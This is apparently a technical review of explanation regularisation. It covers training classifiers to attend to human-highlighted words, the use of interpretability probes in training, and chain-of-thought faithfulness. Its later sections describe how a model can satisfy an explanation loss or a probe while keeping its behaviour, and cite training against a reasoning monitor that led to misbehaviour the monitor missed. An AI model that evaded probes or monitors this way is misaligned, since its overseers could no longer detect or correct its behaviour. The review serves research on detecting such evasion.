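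The film snippets are a harsher test of whether it matters which words people highlight, because annotators marked nearly half of the words. Where they had marked most of a snippet, the "random" target was all the words they had left unmarked. After training on all the snippets, BERT still scored 0.89 to 0.91 with random targets, compared with 0.91 or 0.92 with human highlights and 0.89 with labels alone.

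Adding human highlights to the training sometimes lowered a model's score. When DeBERTa was trained on all 1,472 film reviews, it scored 0.64 on a set of consumer reviews with labels alone, but between 0.35 and 0.54 with highlights added, depending on the loss function.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the penalty hinders overfitting by adding noise to training. To check this, they shuffled the labels, so that a network could only memorise the training examples. Without a penalty, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With a penalty, neither overfitted during the experiment, and the loss curves were similar whether humans had chosen the words or they were picked at random.

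Stacey and colleagues had found that shuffled targets lowered accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that they trained on 550,000 examples, where overfitting is less of a danger than with a few hundred. Another is how the two groups turned highlights into target weights. Herrewijnen and colleagues apply a softmax to the zeros and ones, so a marked token receives *e* ≈ 2.72 times the weight of an unmarked one. An average film review has 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked, so the marked tokens together receive

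33*e* / (33*e* + 456) ≈ 0.16

of the target attention. The other 84% goes to unmarked tokens. A random target of the same size shares about 90% of its attention with the human one, which leaves little room for the two to have different effects. Stacey and colleagues assign all the attention to the marked words. This cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the five losses in the 2026 experiments use only the marks and not the softmax weights.

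The researchers tested whether changing a network's attention changed other attributions. They used SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution by averaging the effect of adding it to many different selections of the other words. They measured agreement with human highlights by AUC, which here is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. For BERT trained on all the film snippets, penalising the KL divergence between attention and human highlights raised the AUC of the attention weights from 0.49 to 0.83, while the AUC of the SHAP scores fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Across their experiments, agreement between attention and human highlights did not correlate with agreement between SHAP and human highlights. Ferreira and colleagues had reported similar results for other attribution methods in 2025. Either the networks still used much the same words as before, or SHAP was too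 coarse to detect the change.

### Planted punctuation

Ordinary reviews contain many words that reveal the label, so a network can do well without using the words people marked. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore added a spurious cue to a quarter, half or three quarters of 500 film reviews, ending sentences in positive reviews with exclamation marks and those in negative reviews with question marks. They then tested the networks on reviews with the same cues, reviews with the cues swapped, and unmodified reviews.

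Networks trained on labels alone had an F1 of at least 0.95 on the test where the cues matched those in training. The table shows F1 for the other two tests and the share of training reviews that contained cues.

| Model and loss | Marked words | Swapped cues, 25% | Swapped cues, 50% | Swapped cues, 75% | Unmodified, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | None | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
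| BERT, squared error | Human | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| BERT, squared error | Random | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa, labels only | None | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error | Human | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error | Random | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| DeBERTa, order loss | Human | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| DeBERTa, order loss | Random | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

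A score near zero on swapped cues means the network followed the planted punctuation and got almost every review wrong. With cues in 25% of the training reviews, human highlights beat random words in seven of the ten combinations of model and loss, tied in two and lost in one. The random targets never included the planted exclamation and question marks, so they also drew attention away from the cue. The advantage of human highlights therefore probably comes from the words they directed it towards.

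BERT's results on unmodified reviews fit this account. With cues in three quarters of the training data, human highlights raised its score from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words raised it only to 0.57. The network had learned to recognise sentiment from the text, but its predictions still followed the punctuation whenever a cue was present. With the same share of cues in training, BERT scored no higher than 0.01 on reviews with swapped cues, regardless of the loss or target. DeBERTa with KL divergence also stayed at 0.06, whichever words the target marked.

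In the most striking single result, DeBERTa with absolute error scored 0.73 with human rationales and 0.52 with random words. This is weak evidence by itself, because the standard deviations across the three runs were 0.24 and 0.34, which gives the difference of 0.21 a standard error of about 0.24. Random words with the order loss scored slightly higher than either, at 0.74.

Some of the published figures also appear to be copying errors. For DeBERTa with squared error, the average scores for human and random words are identical in every column, so they can't be used to judge the value of human highlights. Several standard deviations are repeated at all three cue levels.

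Another experiment put cues in half of the training reviews and varied the strength of the penalty. When the targets were human highlights, stronger penalties raised the score on swapped cues. This makes the advantage of human highlights less likely to be due to chance, and suggests that a penalty tuned for ordinary accuracy may be too weak to overcome a spurious feature.

### Predicting which rationales will help

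If highlights help only in some tasks, it would be useful to identify those tasks before training. Sufficiency looks like a natural guide. Kamp and colleagues compute it as

*s* = *P*(correct label | full text) − *P*(correct label | marked words only)

A value near zero means the classifier does as well with the marked words alone as with the whole text. They expected rationales with low values to be the most useful in training.

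Researchers trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 classification tasks. For each task, they trained each model three times with human highlights as targets for its attention and three times without. Highlights raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of task and model, but the gain was consistent across runs in only ten. Five of those ten were for BERT, and none were for GPT-Neo. BERT's largest gain was in detecting arguments on new topics, where highlights raised F1 by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

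Sufficiency did not predict these differences. For BERT, tasks with lower sufficiency tended to benefit more, but the correlation of −0.49 came from six datasets and was not significant. For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent.

For individual texts, the results tended to be contrary to expectations. In the task where highlights had helped BERT most, the trained network classified the tenth of texts with the highest values of *s* correctly 62 percentage points more often than the tenth with the lowest. Kamp and colleagues conclude that *s* mainly reflects how the unmarked words interact with the marked ones.

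Part of the pattern follows from the formula. In a task with two classes, *s* can reach 0.6 only if the original classifier gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, so its prediction was right. *s* can fall to −0.6 only if that probability was at most 0.4, so the prediction was wrong. A high value may therefore show only that the classifier already handles the text well.

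### Incomplete highlights and disagreement

Annotators often leave good evidence unmarked, and they differ in how much they mark. Kamp and colleagues examined the effect of this disagreement using a hate speech dataset in which several people had highlighted each post. They combined the highlights by keeping either every word that anyone had marked or only the words that everyone had marked. If one person marks words 2 and 3, another marks words 3 and 4, and a third marks only word 3, the inclusive version contains words 2, 3 and 4, while the strict version contains only word 3.

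The inclusive highlights were closer to sufficient for all four models and mostly more useful in training. Two models gained more from them than from the highlights for any other task, while BERT gained least from the strict highlights. On this dataset, including some doubtful words did less harm than leaving out words that only some annotators had noticed. This single comparison suggests that a cautious annotator working alone may supply poorer rationales than a generous one.

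People and networks may also need different evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a word that is informative to a reader may be of little use to a model, and vice versa. Agreement among annotators would not reveal this difference.

### The cost of highlights

To measure how much time rationales add, Joshi and colleagues asked 178 crowdworkers to annotate 200 film snippets. On average, choosing a label took 141 seconds, highlighting the reasons for a given label took 110, and doing both took 263, a little under twice as long as labelling alone. This is in line with the earlier timing studies.

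They then started with 1,000 labelled snippets and compared ways of spending more annotation time. On reviews from new sources, spending 30 minutes highlighting 16 snippets did about as well as spending 24 hours labelling 615 new ones. Sixteen highlighted snippets contain little information about which words matter in general, so a comparison with random highlights would be especially informative here.

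Labels did better when annotators had more time. After 48 hours of annotation, classifiers trained with new labels classified both versions of a contrast-set review correctly in 77.1% of cases, and those trained with new labels and highlights did so in 78.7%. Highlights alone raised the figure from 71.8% to 73.4%. At 110 seconds each, the original 1,000 snippets would take about 31 hours to highlight.

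More highlights did not reliably improve accuracy. With the full set of training snippets, accuracy on long film reviews was 89.8% without highlights, 92.4% when a random 5% of snippets had them, 86.2% at 15%, 89.8% at 50% and 95.5% at 100%. When the highlighted 5% were instead the snippets on which the original classifier's highest attributions were weakest, accuracy was 96.5%. Choosing snippets this way gave no clear advantage on artificial sentences designed to test single abilities, such as coping with typing errors.

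For sentiment, a published list of positive and negative words can replace human highlights in individual texts with almost no loss of accuracy. Using input times gradient with absolute error, word lists gave 95.8% accuracy on long film reviews, compared with 95.5% for human highlights, and 94.1% on restaurant reviews, compared with 94.6%. On the artificial sentences, however, only one of the six methods that used word lists made fewer errors on average than training on labels alone.

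## Models that satisfy the explanation loss without changing how they decide

When Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT to attend to highlighted words, the attention weights changed a great deal but the SHAP scores hardly changed. A network can lower an explanation loss by relying less on the unhighlighted words, or by rearranging its internal calculations so that the attribution method used in the loss no longer registers those words, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

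### One decision rule, three sets of attributions

A small attention network shows how this can happen. It classifies film reviews using the two inputs of the earlier saturation example: *x*₁ for the word "enchanting", which an annotator has marked, and *x*₂ for the studio's name. The lower layer outputs one number for each word's position. The top layer averages these two numbers, using attention weights that are the same for every review, and multiplies the result by 5 to get the logit.

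In the direct network, the lower layer passes both numbers on unchanged, and the top layer gives "enchanting" a weight of 0.2 and the studio's name 0.8. The logit is

5(0.2*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂) = *x*₁ + 4*x*₂

In the copying network, the lower layer does the averaging, so its output at the position of "enchanting" is 0.2*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂. The top layer puts all its attention weight on that position, which matches the annotator's highlight, so an explanation loss on the top-layer attention is zero. But the logit is still *x*₁ + 4*x*₂, so the studio's name counts four times as much as "enchanting".

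Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, multiplies the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches the top. In the copying network, it gives 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for "enchanting" and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the studio's name, which exposes the copying. However, it ignores the size of the numbers the layers pass on. In the rescaling network, the lower layer multiplies *x*₁ by 2/9 and *x*₂ by 8, and the top layer uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The logit is again the same, but rollout now gives "enchanting" the higher score.

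Each cell in the table gives the value for "enchanting" and then the value for the studio's name, for a review that contains both.

| Network | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input times gradient | Drop in logit if the word is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Copying | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Rescaling | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

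Input times gradient depends only on how the output varies with the input, so it is the same for all three networks, which compute the same function. Rearranging the layers therefore cannot lower a loss that uses it. Such a loss can still miss a word's influence at points between the training inputs, as in the earlier network with two ReLU units.

Researchers have produced misleading attributions on purpose. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues penalised attention to certain words, such as those that indicate gender. This penalty works much like an explanation loss with a mask over those words. Attention to the words fell with little loss of accuracy, but the networks still relied on them. The manipulated attention also misled people into thinking that a biased network did not use gender.

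*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) altered the input instead of the network. The researchers could make barely visible changes to an image that produced an attribution map of their choice while the network's output stayed almost the same. They traced this to the strong curvature of the network's function, which lets the gradient change sharply over a short distance.

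### Checking with attribution methods outside the loss

These demonstrations show that misleading attributions are possible, but not that ordinary explanation regularisation produces them. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether it does, using BigBird, the same model as Joshi and colleagues. They trained it on 6,920 film-review snippets from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and generated the highlights with a heuristic by Carton and colleagues. The explanation loss was the absolute error between the highlights and one of three attributions: top-layer attention, attention rollout or input times gradient. They ran each version 15 times.

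They then computed attributions with these three methods and with three others that are too slow or use too much memory for training. ALTI measures how much each word's vector contributes to the output of each attention block, then combines the layers similarly to rollout. DecompX splits the vector at every position into parts that come from each input word and carries these parts through the network. One version stops before the final classifier and the other includes it.

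The table shows agreement with the highlights on validation snippets, again as the AUC of marked against unmarked words, here in percentages.

| Guided attribution | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
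| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Guiding the attention raised the attention weights' agreement with the highlights by 43 points but barely changed agreement for most of the other explanation methods. The rise in ALTI, from 59.0 to 64.5, is too large to be chance, given standard deviations of under 3 points across 15 runs. But ALTI uses the top layer's attention weights, so some of the rise may follow directly from the change in those weights.

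In a layer-by-layer check, attention guidance improved agreement only in the top layer. Ferreira and colleagues also compared how each method ranked the words of a text in guided and unguided networks. For methods other than the guided attention, the rankings differed about as much as they did between two unguided runs. The copying network would produce these results, but they do not prove that BigBird copied words in this way.

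Guidance with rollout or input times gradient barely changed even the guided attribution. To find the lowest explanation loss they could reach, Ferreira and colleagues trained networks on that loss alone. With rollout it fell to 0.032, half the 0.064 they got when training on both losses. With attention the two values were closer, at 0.030 and 0.040. They had chosen the penalty strength *λ* from 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 by its effect on cross-entropy, which favours settings that change the classifier little. Raising *λ* as far as 100 brought the explanation loss close to its minimum but increased the cross-entropy, more with rollout than with attention.

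Attention guidance did help somewhat on reviews from other sources. F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on the long film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues (Movies in the benchmark) and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp. Much of the gain came from fewer bad runs, with the standard deviation on Movies falling from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Most of the unguided attributions had not changed, so greater reliance on the highlighted words probably does not explain the gain.

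### Forcing the explanation loss down

With a fixed *λ*, training can leave the explanation loss high if lowering it would cost too much accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also set a limit on it:

minimise *L*_cls(*θ*) subject to *L*_expl(*θ*) ≤ *b*

Here *L*_cls is the cross-entropy, *L*_expl is the explanation loss and *b* is a bound close to the lowest explanation loss they had obtained. To solve this, they used a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable strength *μ* ≥ 0:

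*L*_cls(*θ*) + *μ*(*L*_expl(*θ*) − *b*)

Training alternates between adjusting the weights to lower this total and updating *μ*, which rises if the explanation loss exceeds *b* and falls if the loss is below *b*. For example, if *b* is 0.03 and the loss is 0.064, *μ* keeps growing until the loss comes close to 0.03. The researchers kept only networks whose explanation loss on validation data was less than 10% above the validation bound.

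| Guided attribution, with bound | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Penalising the attention weights more strongly made them agree better with the highlights, but both DecompX scores were slightly lower than in networks trained on labels alone. Training on rollout changed the scores from every explanation method by a wide margin. The rescaling network shows that a network could satisfy rollout without changing its decisions, but DecompX would have revealed this because it takes the size of the vectors into account. BigBird therefore probably came to rely more on the highlighted words.

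The difference lies in which calculations the loss covers. Top-layer attention is a local attribution, meaning that it describes a single layer. Its score for a position does not depend on which words contributed to the vector there. Rollout is global and combines all the layers. If **A**ₗ is the table of attention weights in layer *l* and **I** is the identity matrix, rollout computes

**R**ₗ = ½(**A**ₗ + **I**)**R**ₗ₋₁

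The identity matrix accounts for the residual connection, which carries each position's vector past the layer unchanged (the toy network has no such connection). **R**ₗ depends on the attention in layer *l* and, through **R**ₗ₋₁, on the attention in every layer below, so its gradient with respect to the network's weights includes a term for each of these layers. Copying an unmarked word in a lower layer therefore raises that word's rollout score and the loss. A loss on top-layer attention also sends gradients to the lower layers, because they produce the vectors that the top layer compares, but it doesn't penalise mixing words there.

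The bound reduced accuracy when the guided attribution was global. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Training | Film snippets (test) | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, fixed *λ* | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Attention, bound | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, bound | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
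| Input times gradient, bound | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The fall from 91.0 to 75.8 on Movies overstates the typical drop. Scores there had a standard deviation of 15.1 points across runs, and training was so unstable that only about one run in three lowered both losses, so getting 15 such networks required training extra ones. The rollout results are steadier. The drop on Movies with rollout could be chance, but scores also fell by about 3 points on the original snippets and 2 on Yelp.

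Ferreira and colleagues conclude that relying more on the highlighted words does not seem to cause the gains on new data. Their attention results support this well. The bounded results have another possible explanation, because a network whose agreement with the highlights is close to the maximum must also ignore good evidence that the highlights missed. A moderate shift towards the highlighted words might still help. However, agreement with the highlights did not predict a network's F1 on new data, so it could not be used to choose the networks that would do well there.

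The study used one model and one task. The researchers ran deletion tests of faithfulness only on networks trained on labels alone, and ALTI and DecompX did best. The evidence on whether guided networks had changed therefore comes from attribution methods whose faithfulness after guidance is unknown.

### The dispute over training on a network's internals

In 2026, researchers argued over a broader version of this problem. Developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in a language model's activations (the numbers its layers compute), such as whether the model is stating something false. If they also train the model to score well on the probe, the model may stop making false statements, or the probe may stop detecting them.

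In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, argues for using such tools in training. It argues that developers currently choose data, train a model and only then find out what it has learned. In its example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate speech gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits the gradient update into labelled components, some for arithmetic and some for pirate speech, and wants developers to be able to choose between them.

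Goodfire concedes that simple versions fail. If developers delete the pirate components from the gradient, the model learns pirate speech another way. If they differentiate through a probe and add its score to the loss, the model can keep the behaviour while its activations change so that the probe no longer detects it. For a linear probe with score **v** · **h**, where **h** holds the activations, the gradient with respect to **h** is **v**. Training can therefore shift the activations in the direction opposite to **v** while later layers adjust to the shift, much as attention guidance changed one layer of BigBird. Goodfire's principle is to avoid "fighting backprop", meaning that the intervention should not work against what the model learns from the data.

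Its main example is a system for reducing hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They first had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check Gemma's claims by web search, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma must maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

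The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the response. If *R*(*y*) is the reward for response *y*, training follows

∇E[*R*(*y*)] = E[*R*(*y*) ∇log *P*(*y*)]

where *P*(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained writes *y*. The formula contains no derivative of the probe, and changing the trained model's activations cannot affect the reward unless it changes the text. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy.

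After 360 training steps, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from resolving the false claims. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The 58% reduction is therefore mostly evidence for using probes while a model runs, rather than for training against them.

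Two results suggest that training did not just teach the model to evade the probes. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. The reward probes also selected good corrections equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. But Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so it may have missed any errors that the probes learned from its labels. Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

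Critics object to the approach in principle, since a model that passes a test it was trained to pass provides little evidence of good behaviour. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two earlier statements of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that penalising the thoughts a detector flags partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need the same tools to find out when a model is misbehaving.

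Byrnes agrees with this for straightforward training of language models. He sees a possible exception in systems that keep beliefs and desires separate, as he thinks the brain does. For example, human compassion responds to the belief that a friend is suffering, but the resulting reward does not directly rewrite that belief. He later corrected himself, adding that if such a system happens to act deceptively without setting off the detector, the reward will still make it repeat that action. Goodfire's frozen copy has a similar weakness, since training would reinforce any misleading text that happened to score well.

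In *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), an online discussion of an essay by the company Goodfire, one participant argues that choosing between gradient components helps only if developers can interpret all of them, because otherwise the optimisation pressure moves into the components nobody understands.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends the research without endorsing its use in the most advanced models. Its author argues that all training rewards some proxy for good behaviour, and that it is an empirical question whether a proxy based on internals fails sooner than one based on outputs. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route, so a probe used in training does not need to be unbreakable if learning the desired behaviour is easier than evading the probe. The author is more worried about retraining the probe repeatedly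 during training, which would select for models that no probe can read. In the replies, a critic predicts that companies will adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it causes concealment.

Later work examined when the measure degrades. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively supports more use of proxies, though it accepts that they also partly reward hidden misbehaviour. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews several papers that found some uses of internals acceptable. It distinguishes direct from indirect pressure to fool a tool, and cites a finding by Taufeeque and colleagues that standard policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, put no direct pressure on a model to manipulate its activations. On the critics' side, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI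 result in which training against a monitor of the model's written reasoning led to bad behaviour that the monitor could not detect.

The BigBird results don't support a general verdict for or against guidance, because its effect depended on the method. Attention guidance made top-layer attention unreliable as a measure of what the network used, as the critics would predict. Guidance through rollout seems to have changed the decisions themselves, but it reduced accuracy.

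### Telling real change from superficial change

The most direct way to test whether a network still relies on a feature is to change that feature in the input. In the toy networks, removing the studio's name lowers the logit by 4 whatever the attention weights are. If training had ended the reliance on the name, the drop would be close to zero. The test should include reviews that contain only the studio's name, because "enchanting" might otherwise mask the effect. Reliance on a known spurious feature can also be tested with data that break or reverse its link with the label, as in the experiments with planted punctuation.

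When no spurious feature is known, researchers can apply the comprehensiveness test of DeYoung and colleagues to the highlighted words. A network that has learned to rely more on those words should score higher after guided training than before. Also testing the network with the words replaced by neutral ones, instead of deleting them, would help to separate greater reliance on them from a reaction to broken sentences.

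Attribution methods that the loss doesn't use are a useful second check, provided that they don't share too much with the one it does use. ALTI, for example, shares too much with top-layer attention. The faithfulness of these methods also needs retesting on the guided network. Goodfire proposes a similar division for language models, with fast tools for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges that the most successful current tools share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be.

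Researchers can train a new probe on the finished model. If the old probe no longer detects the concept but the new one does, and the bad behaviour continues, the model has evaded the old probe. If the new probe doesn't detect the concept either, the concept may have disappeared or may have taken a form that this kind of probe cannot detect. To tell which, researchers need to check the model's behaviour using labels that come from neither the probe nor its teacher. For hallucinations, people could check a sample of claims against reliable sources.

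Better accuracy on new data cannot replace these tests, because random highlights can raise it too.

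## Why the penalty does not carry over directly to models that write a rationale first

The explanation losses described so far apply to a network that gets from its input to its output in one calculation. A language model that writes its reasons first works in two stages, and a word in the prompt can affect the answer in either of them. Let *x* be the prompt, *r* the whole generated rationale and *a* the answer. The probability that the model writes a particular rationale and then a particular answer is

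*p*(*r*, *a* | *x*) = *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*)

How often the model gives the answer *a* at all depends on every rationale that it might write:

*P*(*a* | *x*) = Σᵣ *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*)

This total corresponds to the class probability of an ordinary classifier, so its gradient is the natural one to penalise. But no computer can calculate the sum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible rationales of 100 tokens. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes this sum as a central challenge in training models to reason.

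A program can instead generate one rationale and use backpropagation to differentiate the answer's probability, but the resulting gradient leaves out the prompt's effect on how the rationale is written. Backpropagation treats the rationale as fixed text because a small change to the prompt alters the token probabilities but not the tokens already sampled from them.

### Three gradients

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program can differentiate with respect to those numbers. The two factors then give three gradients.

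The prompt-to-answer gradient is ∇ₓ log *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*), with the text of the rationale held fixed. A person can annotate it like any classifier's input, by marking the prompt words that should not matter. A zero on a word means that changing it slightly would not affect the answer once the model has written that rationale. But the network's internal states at the rationale's positions still depend on the prompt, and information that reaches the answer through those states counts towards the gradient even if the rationale's words don't express it.

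The prompt-to-rationale gradient is ∇ₓ log *p*(*r* | *x*). The same marks could apply here, and a zero gradient for a word means that the word does not affect how likely the model is to write this rationale. Requiring this can be too strict. If a prompt includes a professor's mistaken opinion, a good rationale may mention the opinion in order to reject it. The probability of that rationale then depends on the opinion, even though the answer does not.

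The rationale-to-answer gradient is ∇ᵣ log *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*), where *x* is the prompt, *r* is the rationale and *a* is the answer. A person could mark parts of the rationale that should not affect the answer, such as filler or a calculation that the model later corrects. But the annotator can only do this after the model has written the rationale, and the marks no longer fit when the model writes a different one for the same prompt. The gradient should be zero on filler, but if it is zero on every token, small changes to the rationale have no effect on the answer.

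There is good evidence that a model's answer can depend heavily on the reasoning it writes first. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' reasoning that steered them away from an item they would normally include in a list of answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of answers with that item fell by a median of 88 percentage points with extreme hints and 60 points with milder ones. For Qwen3-235B, it fell by about 94 points with either kind.

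Researchers can also estimate all three kinds of influence without gradients. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split the prompt and the output into units such as sentences. They remove one unit at a time, run the model once on the shortened text, and record the change in the log probability of each later unit. A linear model then gives every pair of units a coefficient, with separate coefficients for a prompt sentence's effect on the answer, its effect on each step of the rationale, and each step's effect on the answer. Because the method analyses a single rationale and never generates a new one, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units, but the method does not measure how often the model would have written something else.

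### Why highlights conflict with a faithful rationale

If the prompt *x* affects the answer *a* only through the written rationale *r*, then *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) = *p*(*a* | *r*). *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this equality to define a faithful chain of thought. When it holds, the gradient of *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) with respect to the prompt is zero at every word, relevant or not.

Any explanation loss that requires attribution on highlighted words penalises a model that answers from its written rationale alone. Suppose an annotator has highlighted "enchanting" in a film review, and the model writes that the reviewer found the romance enchanting, so the review is positive. If the answer follows from that sentence alone, the prompt-to-answer gradient for "enchanting" in the review is zero, and the loss is large. To lower the loss, the model would have to take information directly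 from the review, bypassing the sentence it wrote. The rationale would then be a less complete account of how the model reached its answer.

A mask that covers only irrelevant words avoids this conflict, but a model with a faithful rationale then automatically incurs no penalty. The gradient on the masked words is zero for the same reason as the gradient on the relevant words, even if the masked words determined what the rationale said.

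### A hint that acts through the rationale

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A model chooses between answers 0 and 1 after writing one of two rationales, *R*₁ or *R*₀. The answer step uses the rationale but not the prompt, and gives answer 1 with probability 0.95 after *R*₁ and 0.05 after *R*₀. Without a hint, the two rationales are equally likely. A misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer 1, raises the probability of *R*₁ to 0.9.

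| Prompt | Probability of *R*₁ | Probability of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Misleading hint | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 |

Suppose a person marks the hint as irrelevant and training penalises the gradient of the answer given the rationale. That gradient is zero on the hint, so the penalty is zero, even though the hint has raised the probability of answer 1 by 36 percentage points. With the rationale fixed, even deleting the whole hint would leave the answer step unchanged, so the zero penalty is not caused by saturation or by gaps between training points.

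Causal mediation analysis separates the two routes. The direct effect is the change in the answer when researchers add the hint to the prompt but keep the rationales the model wrote without it. In the example, this is zero. The indirect effect is the change when they leave the hint out but use the rationales the model wrote with it. This is the full 36 points.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran the second kind of test on a real model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a rationale that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated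 this with one more sentence each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences, with no single sentence responsible.

Some of this rise would occur with any rationale that leads to the same answer, since the researchers selected rationales that did. But the hint also changed how the model reasoned in general. The word "Wait", which can mark where a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) also found that rationales that never mention a hint can carry part of its influence on the answer.

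### The gradient of the total answer probability

The product rule gives the gradient that accounts for both routes:

∇ₓ*P*(*a* | *x*) = Σᵣ *p*(*r* | *x*) ∇ₓ*p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) + Σᵣ *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) ∇ₓ*p*(*r* | *x*)

The first sum is an average over the model's own rationales, so a program can estimate it by generating a few of them. The second sum is not yet an average, because the gradient has replaced the probability *p*(*r* | *x*). The identity ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p* restores it:

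∇ₓ*P*(*a* | *x*) = Eᵣ[ ∇ₓ*p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) + *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) ∇ₓ log *p*(*r* | *x*) ]

The expression inside the brackets, written *ĝ*(*r*) below, estimates the gradient from a single rationale. Its second term raises the estimate for words that make helpful rationales more likely. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) derives the same identity for gradients with respect to a model's parameters, where it is known as the score-function estimator or REINFORCE. The identity also underlies the reinforcement learning formula for Goodfire's hallucination probes.

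To apply the formula to the example, let *h* be the strength of the hint, from 0 to 1, and let the log-odds of *R*₁ be *h* log 9, so that the probability of *R*₁ is 0.5 at *h* = 0 and 0.9 at *h* = 1. At *h* = 1, the derivative of log *p*(*r* | *x*) is 0.22 for *R*₁ and −1.98 for *R*₀. Multiplying by the probabilities of answer 1 gives estimates of 0.95 × 0.22 = 0.21 and 0.05 × −1.98 = −0.10. Since the model writes *R*₁ nine times out of ten, the estimates average 0.18, which is the true gradient.

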